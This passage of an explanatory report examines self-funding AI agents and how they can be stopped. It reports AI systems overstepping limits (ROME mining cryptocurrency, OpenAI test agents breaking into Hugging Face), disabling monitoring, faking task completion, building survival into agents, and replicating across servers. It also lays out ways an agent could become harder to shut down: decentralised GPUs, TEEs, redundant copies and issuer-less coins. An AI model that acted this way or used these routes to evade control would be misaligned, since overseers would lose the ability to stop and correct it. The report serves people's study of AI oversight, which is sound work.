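Wen could also influence the agents through the update page. If thousands of them regularly check it for new code, a version instructing them to stop could reach many within hours. But each agent decides whether to install an update, and people who run altered versions may get their updates elsewhere. The page would also be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to take over many agents at once.

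The stablecoin issuer, presumably Circle, can freeze only the money still in the wallet. Suppose our agent has $60 there and has already turned $40 into Conway credits. A freeze would leave it with the $40 in credits, which would last a little over 3 days at $12 a day. The public registry would make the right wallet easier to find, as long as the agent hadn't opened another.

The person who started the agent can end the program if it runs on their own computer. If it runs on Conway Cloud, they may need the company's help. Conway Research lists commands that let the creator check the agent's status, read its logs and add money, but none that stops it.

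Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Operational independence means working without ongoing human supervision, which an Automaton does. Resource autonomy means obtaining enough money and computing power without a fixed human sponsor. Nobody has demonstrated this, and Wen's credit cards seem to contradict it. Persistence means that no single party can easily shut the agent down, but Conway Cloud can easily shut down an Automaton. Adaptive capability means changing methods or code as conditions change. An Automaton can edit its code, but Qu and colleagues warn that agents that modify themselves often break things that used to work.

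Qu and colleagues expected the first developers to take a share of the profit, through a shared wallet or a kind of tax on copies whose balance passes a certain level. Wen chose independent wallets, but his agents buy their servers and inference from his company, Conway, so it can earn money from them without taking a share of their profit. If the agents ever become profitable, Conway will have a commercial reason to keep them running. That would be a conflict of interest, because Conway is also the party best placed to stop them.

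### Buterin's objection and Wen's defence

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied to Wen on 19 February that the project was wrong. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes his main complaint, that it is bad for the world to lengthen "the feedback distance between humans and AIs". An agent that asks its owner before each purchase gets corrected within minutes, whereas the agent with $100 can work for two weeks before a person has to look at it, or indefinitely if it turns a profit. Buterin added that such agents currently produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems.

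He also objected to the claim that the agent was independent. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* reports his argument that an agent running on models from OpenAI and Anthropic isn't sovereign, because it depends on the kind of centralised company that Ethereum exists to resist. He said Ethereum's purpose is to free people, not to create something else that acts freely while people's own situation stays the same or gets worse.

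Fixing the second of Buterin's complaints would make the first worse. The dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic is one of the things that would let somebody stop an Automaton. If Wen moved his agents to models that no company controls, they would be more sovereign, but the feedback distance would be longer. Buterin's first complaint is more important for anybody worried about control. According to Christopher, Buterin wants Ethereum to provide guardrails for agents, including limits on what they can spend.

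Wen defends such agents by arguing that they are coming anyway and are safer if people build them in the open. According to the TBPN Digest summary, he accepts that agents may waste their users' money or exploit platforms at scale, but would rather have a community watch this happen than have it develop in private. Nader Dabit, a software developer, made the related point that crypto has usually progressed because somebody released something strange before anyone understood why it mattered.

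Publishing Automaton's code lets people find faults in it and see how its spending works, but it also gives the code to people who will delete the constitution. Most of the danger and most of the control lie outside the code. To judge whether these agents are getting harder to stop, outsiders would need to know how many are running, how many make a profit and how they do it. Conway's servers hold much of that information, and Wen has chosen to be vague about the part he discussed. His argument would be a lot stronger if he also published the agents' accounts.

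Christopher takes a position between the two, wanting more experiments like this one but in controlled settings. That seems right, and Conway Cloud would be a decent place for them if it were run that way, because one company can see every agent on it and shut any of them down.

### Removing the dependencies

A developer who wanted a truly independent agent would have to replace Conway Cloud and the closed models. Each replacement would remove somebody's power to stop the agent, and most would also cost money or make the agent less reliable.

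If an agent uses an open-weight model, the model's developer can't cut off the agent's access. But an Automaton that uses Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model offered by Conway Cloud, still has to get every answer through Conway. To use the model without an intermediary, the agent has to run it on a machine it rents.

That is a lot more expensive for a small agent. At prim.sh's price, one GPU server costs $26.40 a day, even when idle. With revenue of $5 a day, our agent would lose $21.40 a day, and its $100 would last less than 5 days instead of 14. It would also have to use a fairly small model, which may earn less. The company that owns the server can still switch it off.

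A decentralised GPU market spreads that power among many owners. *The Agent Economy* proposes how agents might use one. Owners register their machines on a blockchain with a price and a description of their capabilities, agents bid for time from their own wallets, and a smart contract assigns the machines and handles payment. If one owner disconnects an agent, it can rent from another. The paper does not report any agents already using this design, which depends on enough suitable machines being available. Wu found that far fewer machines were active on one such market than were listed.

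According to Allen and colleagues, renting a single GPU on these markets can be much cheaper than renting one from an ordinary cloud company, and small jobs, including inference, are likely to be cheaper overall. Large jobs that need many machines may cost more, because the machines communicate over the public internet, which is slower and less reliable than the cables inside a data centre. There are no good benchmarks for telling which jobs would be cheaper. A decentralised market might therefore reduce the $26.40 for an agent with a small model, but might not for an agent with a large model spread over several owners' machines.

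It also creates a new risk that the agent's money will be stolen. The owner of an ordinary server can read what is stored on it, which may include the key to the agent's wallet. A large hosting company probably won't steal $100 because it has a reputation to protect, but an anonymous owner might.

A TEE is supposed to solve this. According to *The Agent Economy*, an agent inside one can prove that it is running the code it claims to run, that the sealed environment is genuine, and that its secret keys have not leaked. Allen and colleagues add that these proofs hold only if the manufacturer built the hardware as promised and kept no copy of the keys, and if attackers haven't found a weakness in the hardware.

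The machine's owner can still switch it off. If the only copy of the wallet's key is inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), the agent may then lose its money, so it needs a way to recover the key elsewhere. The price of using a TEE depends on the hardware, but requiring one limits the agent to hosts whose chips support it.

Autonomys' *An AI Agent That Manages Its Own Compute and Remembers Itself* describes an attempt to combine some of these parts. The team behind Secret Network, a blockchain company, built a proof of concept in which an agent ran in a confidential computing environment and stored its memory on a separate storage network. If the agent were lost, a replacement could use that memory to continue from where it stopped. The storage also keeps a permanent record of what the agent did, which might help investigators. Autonomys sells the storage, and a proof of concept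 doesn't establish that an agent could support itself this way.

| Version of the agent | Who loses the power to stop it alone | Who can still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton as released | Nobody | Conway Cloud, and in part model developers and the stablecoin issuer |
| With its own open-weight model on a rented GPU | The model's developer | The company that owns the GPU, the stablecoin issuer |
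| On a decentralised GPU market | Any one hosting company, once the agent can move | The owner of each machine, whoever runs the market, the stablecoin issuer |
| Inside TEEs as well | Nobody else, but owners can no longer take its keys or change its code | The same parties, by switching off machines or freezing funds |

Even the agent in the last row needs copies elsewhere to survive a shutdown. Suppose it keeps three copies on servers with different owners, and each owner has a 1 in 10 chance of disconnecting its copy on any given day. If the owners act independently, all three will disconnect their copies on the same day only about once in a thousand days. But three GPU servers cost $79.20 a day at prim.sh's price, and the extra copies may not bring in extra customers. The owners would no longer be acting independently if the police sent them all the same request.

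If the agent also replaced its stablecoin with a coin that has no issuer, the only way left to shut it down would be to find its machines.

### Independent agents and unstoppable ones

Allen and colleagues think people who market crypto wallets for agents confuse two meanings of "autonomy". Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and experience instead of following fixed rules. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet only automates payments that somebody would otherwise have to approve, which an ordinary bank connection can also do, and gives an agent neither kind of autonomy.

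An unstoppable autonomous agent, as Allen and colleagues use the term, would have to be able to decide what to do next and be impossible to turn off. An Automaton meets only the first condition, because Conway can turn it off, while the unchangeable Tornado Cash contracts meet only the second, because they follow fixed rules.

Their warning is still serious, because such an agent could do harm without anyone intending it. Training rewards often don't match exactly what developers want. Allen and colleagues also point to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek resources and protect themselves because both are useful for almost any goal. In most agents that would be an unwelcome side effect, but Wen made survival part of the design, so an Automaton doesn't need to learn that staying online is useful.

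"Unstoppable" is still an exaggeration for an agent on rented machines. Allen and colleagues themselves raise the more precise open question of how anyone could reliably detect and shut down an agent on decentralised infrastructure, where no single party has the authority or ability to intervene. The difficulty is getting many people, each of whom could stop a small part of the agent, to act at about the same time.

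Allen and colleagues want spending caps and circuit breakers built into the infrastructure itself, because on a decentralised system an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done damage, no platform operator can suspend it, and nobody can reverse its payments. For example, a circuit breaker could suspend our $12-a-day agent whenever it spent more than $40 in a day. This would allow the agent's normal work but interrupt the $105 of spending needed to set up and fund a copy, and a person could then check what the agent was doing. A breaker based only on the rate of spending would miss money that moved gradually, so it should also cover payments to new wallets. Allen and colleagues leave open which kinds of behaviour such mechanisms could control.

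*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), a design for an agent with its own cryptographic identity on a blockchain, reaches a similar conclusion from the builder's side. Its planned extensions look harmless individually, but together they would produce a self-funding, self-replicating agent that no single operator could halt. Letting the agent earn and spend its own money would remove the funder's power to stop it, and keeping its keys in a sealed processor would remove the operator's. Another extension would let it create descendants. The paper therefore requires a mechanism for voting to pause the agent before the builder adds both earnings and replication. This order is sensible, but it relies on the builder wanting to be able to pause the agent.

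Qu and colleagues doubt that safeguards or central control can completely prevent self-sovereign agents. They think cloud companies and governments can make these agents rarer, but that someone will eventually run one across several providers and countries, and that it will need to be profitable only in some narrow line of work. They suggest watching for unusual patterns in how software rents servers, making fully automated purchases harder, and checking for a human in sensitive places. All three measures would make an agent more expensive to run, which matters if it has to operate on $5 a day.

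They also argue that rare agents could still do a lot of damage, and compare them with early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains, which all began at the fringe. The malware and botnet comparisons don't fit an agent like Automaton very well. A botnet runs on other people's machines without paying for them, so it can spread without earning anything. An Automaton, like every copy it makes, has to find a paying customer, a donor or a new backer before its balance runs out.

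## Agents that took computing power without permission

Unlike an Automaton, an agent that uses somebody else's machine without permission can keep running until the owner notices it and locks it out.

ROME, a coding agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, began mining cryptocurrency on the servers that were training it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an attack agent that people had built to run on hijacked AI services.

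| | ROME | Hugging Face break-in | Symantec's attack agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose machines | The developer's own training servers | OpenAI's, which ran the models, and Hugging Face's | Strangers' AI services and servers |
| Who noticed | Alibaba Cloud, through its firewall | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Symantec, through a decoy |
| How long it took | Not published | About four and a half days for Hugging Face to lock the agents out, and another week for OpenAI to connect them to the break-in | Unknown |
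| What ended it | Not published | Hugging Face cut the agents' access, and OpenAI later shut down the models | No known end |
| Could a payment control have mattered? | No | Only a limit on the agents' inference | Yes, a cap on the victim's account |

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a programming task in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and receives a score. Training then makes the kinds of action that led to high scores more likely.

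*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several training runs. The team then compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code. It also found in the logs that ROME had started the steps that led to the traffic.

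The AI agent ROME used processors meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Another time, it opened a channel to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control of the machine. Its tasks included no instructions to do either.

This is good evidence that ROME's actions caused the traffic, but rather weak evidence about why ROME took them. The team concludes that such behaviour can arise spontaneously during reinforcement learning and calls it an "instrumental" side effect, which suggests that mining was a means to some other end. That end is unclear, because coins don't help a program pass its tests and ROME had no expenses. If training had rewarded mining, mining should have become more common as training went on, but the team found no clear pattern over time.

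ROME may instead have learned the behaviour earlier, from the enormous amount of code it had trained on. Or some of its tasks may have contained mining software. The team built tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and although it is sure that no prompt asked for mining, an agent reads more than its prompt. The team later planted malicious files in practice tasks to teach ROME to resist them, so it knows that files can mislead an agent. Counting the mining episodes at successive stages of training and repeating the tasks without any suspect files would both help to decide between these explanations. The team's account of the incident includes neither comparison.

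The team also doesn't identify the wallet that received the coins. If ROME had set up a wallet and mined into it, that would have been a first step towards funding itself. If it had only run somebody else's script, the coins probably went to whoever wrote it. The team doesn't say how much ROME mined, how long the mining lasted or what ended it.

A spending cap would not have stopped the mining, because ROME bought nothing. The team was already paying for the processors, so the mining would have slowed training without adding to the bill. Mining also earns money without a customer, so there was no payment for a bank or card network to refuse. If the coin had no issuer, nobody could have frozen it either, though an exchange could have refused to convert it. The firewall detected the mining by checking network traffic.

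### Two shutdowns, a week apart

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents were not supposed to have open access to the internet, but they got it, and many of them broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for something that would help them cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents exchanging messages without permission, of which about 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The agents earned nothing and bought no computing power.

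The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. OpenAI's staff trace it to the test and advise that the run needn't stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to a serious compromise of an internal service, which they take offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
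| 11 July | The agents' activity peaks, mostly directed at Hugging Face |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and stops the tests |
| 23 to 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models that did most of it |

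Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. SecurityBrief UK reports that the company's monitoring software, which uses language models to separate worrying events from routine ones, flagged it. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the agents' first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, an average of one every 22 seconds. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several of them. A company that checked its alerts once a day could have missed that whole stage.

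But Hugging Face could only take back its own machines. The models were running on OpenAI's computers, so the lockout didn't stop the agents from running. On 19 July, six days after the lockout, agents in OpenAI's tests gained extensive control over parts of OpenAI's research systems, which set off the third alert. OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked anyone else. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

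On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. From this, the two companies worked out what had happened. Within hours, OpenAI removed accounts and programs that the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but on 29 July it found one more version, which had little traffic.

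The agents made no payments that could have been refused, so the only payment control that might have mattered was a limit on the inference OpenAI was paying for. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended early on 12 July, more than a day before the lockout. If those runs had reached a preset limit on time or inference, that limit did more to reduce the attack than anything OpenAI's security staff did that week.

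### Rogue AI or negligent security?

OpenAI describes the break-in mainly as a case of models misbehaving. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the models, running with reduced safeguards, acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend) as a failure of security.

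Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News he thought this was the first time "something quite autonomous" had done anything like this (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). One of the three outside investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and perhaps the last. OpenAI has denied that the models acted with malicious intent, and Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

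California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, calling the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses.

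The dates support him to a fair extent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late May, an internal team saw agents messaging one another and getting onto the internet. Staff looked into the alert of 27 June and let the run continue. After the more serious alert of 5 July, they fixed what they had found, but the tests resumed two days later. The leaders in charge of incident response hadn't understood how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

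OpenAI has publicly responded that it is being singled out in the lawsuit over a problem every major AI lab has identified. That is a poor defence against a charge of negligence, because a company that knows agents tend to escape has more reason to guard against it. A better defence, based on OpenAI's own report, would be that it took the compromised service offline within a day of the July alert, and the agents then got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

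The two sides mainly disagree about who should bear the blame and what a court can make OpenAI change. They disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. The agents were rogue in the sense that nobody had authorised what they did, and OpenAI may also have been careless in how it tested them. Bonta's case depends on the agents being dangerous, since a harmless program wouldn't have attacked anyone, even in a badly secured test.

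Bonta makes two legal claims against OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents into other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim. Unlike Arizona's investigation into agents in banks, this is a civil case, so nobody faces prison.

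IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The larger figure is not a count of successful attacks, but the gap is worrying because outsiders can't check how well a company contains its agents if they hear about only a third of the failures.

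The fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 for every violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it names as defendants. If a court found 80 violations by each, they would owe $400,000 together, though the court could count violations in ways that produce a far larger sum. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to and a judge to order changes in how the company operates.

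An automatic stop for training runs would be one of the most useful changes. According to the complaint, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI had become much better at detecting such incidents, and most of the remaining delay was in deciding to act.

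### An attack agent built to run on stolen inference

Unlike OpenAI, which wanted its agents stopped, the operators of the agent Symantec found wanted it to continue. They designed it so that strangers would pay for its inference.

In the summer of 2026, software run by an AI agent's operators found a decoy that Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The software sent the decoy the agent's complete instructions for a model there to carry out. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the agent had about 74 tools and permission to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Its task was to look for vulnerable systems, steal data and passwords, install mining software, and find more AI services to use. Some of the instructions were meant to persuade a commercial model not to refuse. A day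 later, the decoy received a request from a different address that contained a script for mining Monero.

The decoy recorded all of this without running any of it, so Symantec knows what the operators wanted the agent to do but not how much of it the agent has done elsewhere. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec doesn't give the number of successful compromises, but still reports thefts of data as though they had happened. Its headline is also misleading in calling the agent rogue, because the agent does what its operators built it to do.

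Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for AI services, trying stolen passwords or probing for exposed files. The total is evidence that an unprotected AI service attracts a lot of strangers, but it doesn't show how many requests were connected to this agent.

Stolen inference saves an agent's operators money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) points out that it also keeps them anonymous and spares them the bans that a model provider would impose. Whoever runs the inference may not know the agent exists, and if they find out and block it, the agent can move to another unprotected service.

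Symantec's researchers think the agent's tools for finding more services suggest it was designed so that each compromise is "capable of funding the next". This resembles Qu and colleagues' condition for persistence, with hijacked services in place of copies. The agent lasts as long as it finds new services faster than their owners lock it out. Nobody has published either rate or reported that the agent has been stopped. But it has human operators, whom the police could arrest and who presumably receive the Monero it mines.

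It also seems to be part of a wider change in how people use stolen AI access. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said that people who stole access in 2024 were using it for things like college homework. By June 2026, Sysdig had found an attack tool running on somebody's exposed model. Its makers were still testing it, and Sysdig didn't see them use it against anyone else.

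### Limits on the victim's bill

When a thief uses a stolen password for a commercial model, the provider charges the account's owner. This is the only one of the three incidents in which an ordinary spending cap could have made a real difference, and other thefts give an idea of how much.

Google and its security firm Mandiant investigated several thefts of AI access in 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that some victims' bills reached $1 million before the thieves lost access. In one case, a thief ran up nearly $1 million in charges by making more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. At that rate, about $35 a second, a cap of $1,000 a day would have cut the thief off after roughly half a minute.

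The cap has to work automatically. According to Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet*, thieves began using startup founder Colin Parsons's account at 11 p.m. on a Friday. He received about 50 emails overnight, each for a few more dollars, but he was presumably asleep and didn't read them until morning, when he owed $449. Shivam (2026) describes a case from a CrowdStrike report in which software made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, too fast for even someone who is awake to respond.

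A spending cap on one stolen account would only interrupt an agent like the one Symantec found. At $2 a call and one call per step, its 100,000 steps would cost $200,000, so it would need 200 stolen accounts if each had a $1,000 cap. That is a lot for one small group to steal, but some people collect stolen accounts as a business. Help Net Security describes Jet Night, a service that sells access to AI models for about $60 a month, which Google thinks can be profitable only with stolen passwords. The service has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked the passwords, but it found other accounts to use.

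Spending caps also miss thieves who use only a little at a time. One group tested stolen passwords with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts, and Morin warns that moderate use may go unnoticed. A company that normally spends $50,000 a day on inference needs a cap above that amount to keep working, so an agent could spend another $500 a day without reaching the cap. Passwords that expire quickly, which the identity specialist Dan Moore recommends, would probably help such companies more.

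If the agent uses an open-weight model on a company's own computer, the company has no usage bill to cap. It pays only for the electricity and the wear on the machine. The remedy is to require a password, which the owners of exposed models hadn't done.

### Could unauthorised agents survive inside an AI company?

AI companies have far more computing power than most victims of these thefts, and they already run the strongest models on it. METR studied the risk inside these companies in February and March 2026, and has also estimated how far rogue agents could grow outside them. For the study, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information about how each company used them.

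According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going once the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

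The first part is based on the fact that agents had routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. METR didn't know of any agent that had taken an extreme step to gain lasting power, except in artificial scenarios.

The second part rests on agents' weaknesses. They were much worse at stealth and at predicting an opponent's moves than at engineering. The strongest models also worked through hard problems in ordinary language, so a monitor that read their reasoning had a good chance of spotting a plan. To test this, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the researcher could plan in private. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and METR concluded that models of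 the time would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

OpenAI had launched the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in and knew they were running, so it wasn't quite a rogue deployment. It still fits METR's conclusions fairly well, because the agents began something large without permission and most of it was over within days once OpenAI investigated seriously. However, METR's reassurance applies only after a company has started investigating. OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July but didn't begin the investigation that led to the shutdown until 19 July.

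The finding about monitors may already be out of date. In early October, about seven months after METR's assessment, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint.

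## Tests of whether models can obtain money, servers and copies of themselves

The models that broke into Hugging Face ran only on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down once it knew what they had done. If they had copied themselves onto other people's machines, someone would have had to find and shut down every copy. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether models can copy themselves onto other machines. Success rates have risen fast, although the tests are easier than the same task would be outside a laboratory.

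### RepliBench in 2025

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called *RepliBench*. *RepliBench* lists four abilities an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. One is obtaining a model's weights, the parameters a copy needs to run.

| Ability | Example of a task | How models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with a cloud company | Good with cloud companies' websites and crypto payments, some success at persuading simulated people to give money, complete failure on an identity check |
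| Obtaining model weights | Copy a model out of a protected system | Struggled against more realistic defences |
| Running a copy | Start a copy that can start another | Weak |
| Persisting | Keep control of a network of machines | Weak |

The tasks fall into 20 groups, and AISI puts the number of individual tasks at 65 in one place and 86 in another. It scored them by "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds in a share p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, that chance is

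1 − (1 − p)^10

which exceeds 50% once p reaches about 7%. The best of the seven models scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, or in 9 on the hardest versions. A model could reach that score on a task while failing 93% of the time. But the measure makes sense for a rogue agent, which can often try again.

AISI designed the tests mainly to rule out replication. A model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate, but one that can do each step separately might still fail to do them all in a row. In 2025 the identity check was one of the clearest obstacles, though AISI expected newer models to do much better. It was also a smaller obstacle than it seemed, because a model with stablecoins could rent a server over x402 without a bank account.

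Some models may have been more capable than their scores indicated. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had not started, and others recognized that their environment was simulated and refused to continue.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives newer results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Models still did worst at starting copies of themselves and keeping them running. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

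### Copies on the same server

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that 11 of 32 AI systems could already copy themselves. Each system had ten attempts, and one success was enough to count. An attempt succeeded if it left a separate copy running that responded to requests. Success rates rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The researchers mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy of an agent built on a closed model would still depend on the developer's servers.

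OpenAI and Google had reported that their models could complete only a few of the key subtasks, even though those models ranked well above the ones tested at Fudan. The most likely explanation is that Fudan set an easier task. Each system copied itself to a container it already had access to. A container is a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer, so the original and the copy were on the same physical machine.

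A copy like that doesn't make an agent harder to stop, because the server's owner can switch off both at once, and it adds no computing power. To get onto a server at another company, an agent must pay for the server or break into it, then move a very large file across a network. Stopping the agent then requires the second host to act too. A forum post about the Fudan group's earlier paper, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, makes a similar complaint. It accepts that the system copied its files and adapted to errors, but says this fell short of METR's threshold for autonomous replication.

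Pan and colleagues also saw systems copy themselves without explicit instructions, after learning during an unrelated task that people meant to shut them down. The researchers built the scenario to test for this behavior, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary use. Nine months later, AISI wrote that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate, presumably not counting staged cases like this one.

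### Break-ins and copies in 2026

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, had AI agents break into a second server and set up a working model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own weights, which are closed, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

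| Model | Released | Success when it tried | Success including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 33% | 27% |

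Refusals more than halved GPT-5.4's success rate. The Qwen models' refusals are less reassuring because, as AISI notes, people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's tendency to refuse.

Opus 4.6's 81% is its success rate at installing a weaker model, Qwen, rather than a copy of itself. Qwen would then have to continue replicating at its own lower rate. This would still be bad for control, because Anthropic could cut off Opus but not the Qwen copies.

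The larger Qwen model took full control of the target in 64% of its attempts but produced a working copy in only 19%, so most of its break-ins did not lead to a working copy. Air and colleagues then tested whether successful copies could copy themselves to another server. The success rate was 9% for the second server and 6% for the third. Multiplying the three rates gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of copying to all three servers in a row on the first try.

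The smaller Qwen3.6-27B did complete a chain of three, across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. At a 33% success rate per server, a chain of three would succeed only about 4% of the time, so Palisade was lucky, had made other attempts or had an easier setup on those machines.

Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* also quotes security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. O'Reilly is right about the tests, since Air and colleagues describe each target as easy, with one flaw and no defensive layers. But Opus's success rate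 on the same easy target rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, which supports Ladish's concern about the trend. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI escaping by itself.

Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of self-replication but made mistakes when joining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open-weight model, completed the whole sequence. It set up a model on all eight target machines in four of five runs, and on seven in the fifth, according to *Claude团队又搞事* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes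 that the tests were simplified, with some security steps removed.

The eight machines were on Google's cloud, although the title suggests household gadgets. GLM-5.2 was also spreading a different model, with 8 billion parameters. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 Android TV boxes that cost $55 each, but they divided it among the boxes by hand. It produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. They estimate that even 2 million hijacked boxes would provide only about as much inference as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. An agent spread over that many boxes would be very hard to switch off, but also slow and weak.

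Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if those models keep improving at their past rate. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warning about open-weight ones. But results from Palisade, which doesn't compete with the makers of open-weight models, also support the warning. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* says that GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model in the test to finish, and that broad spread is not imminent.

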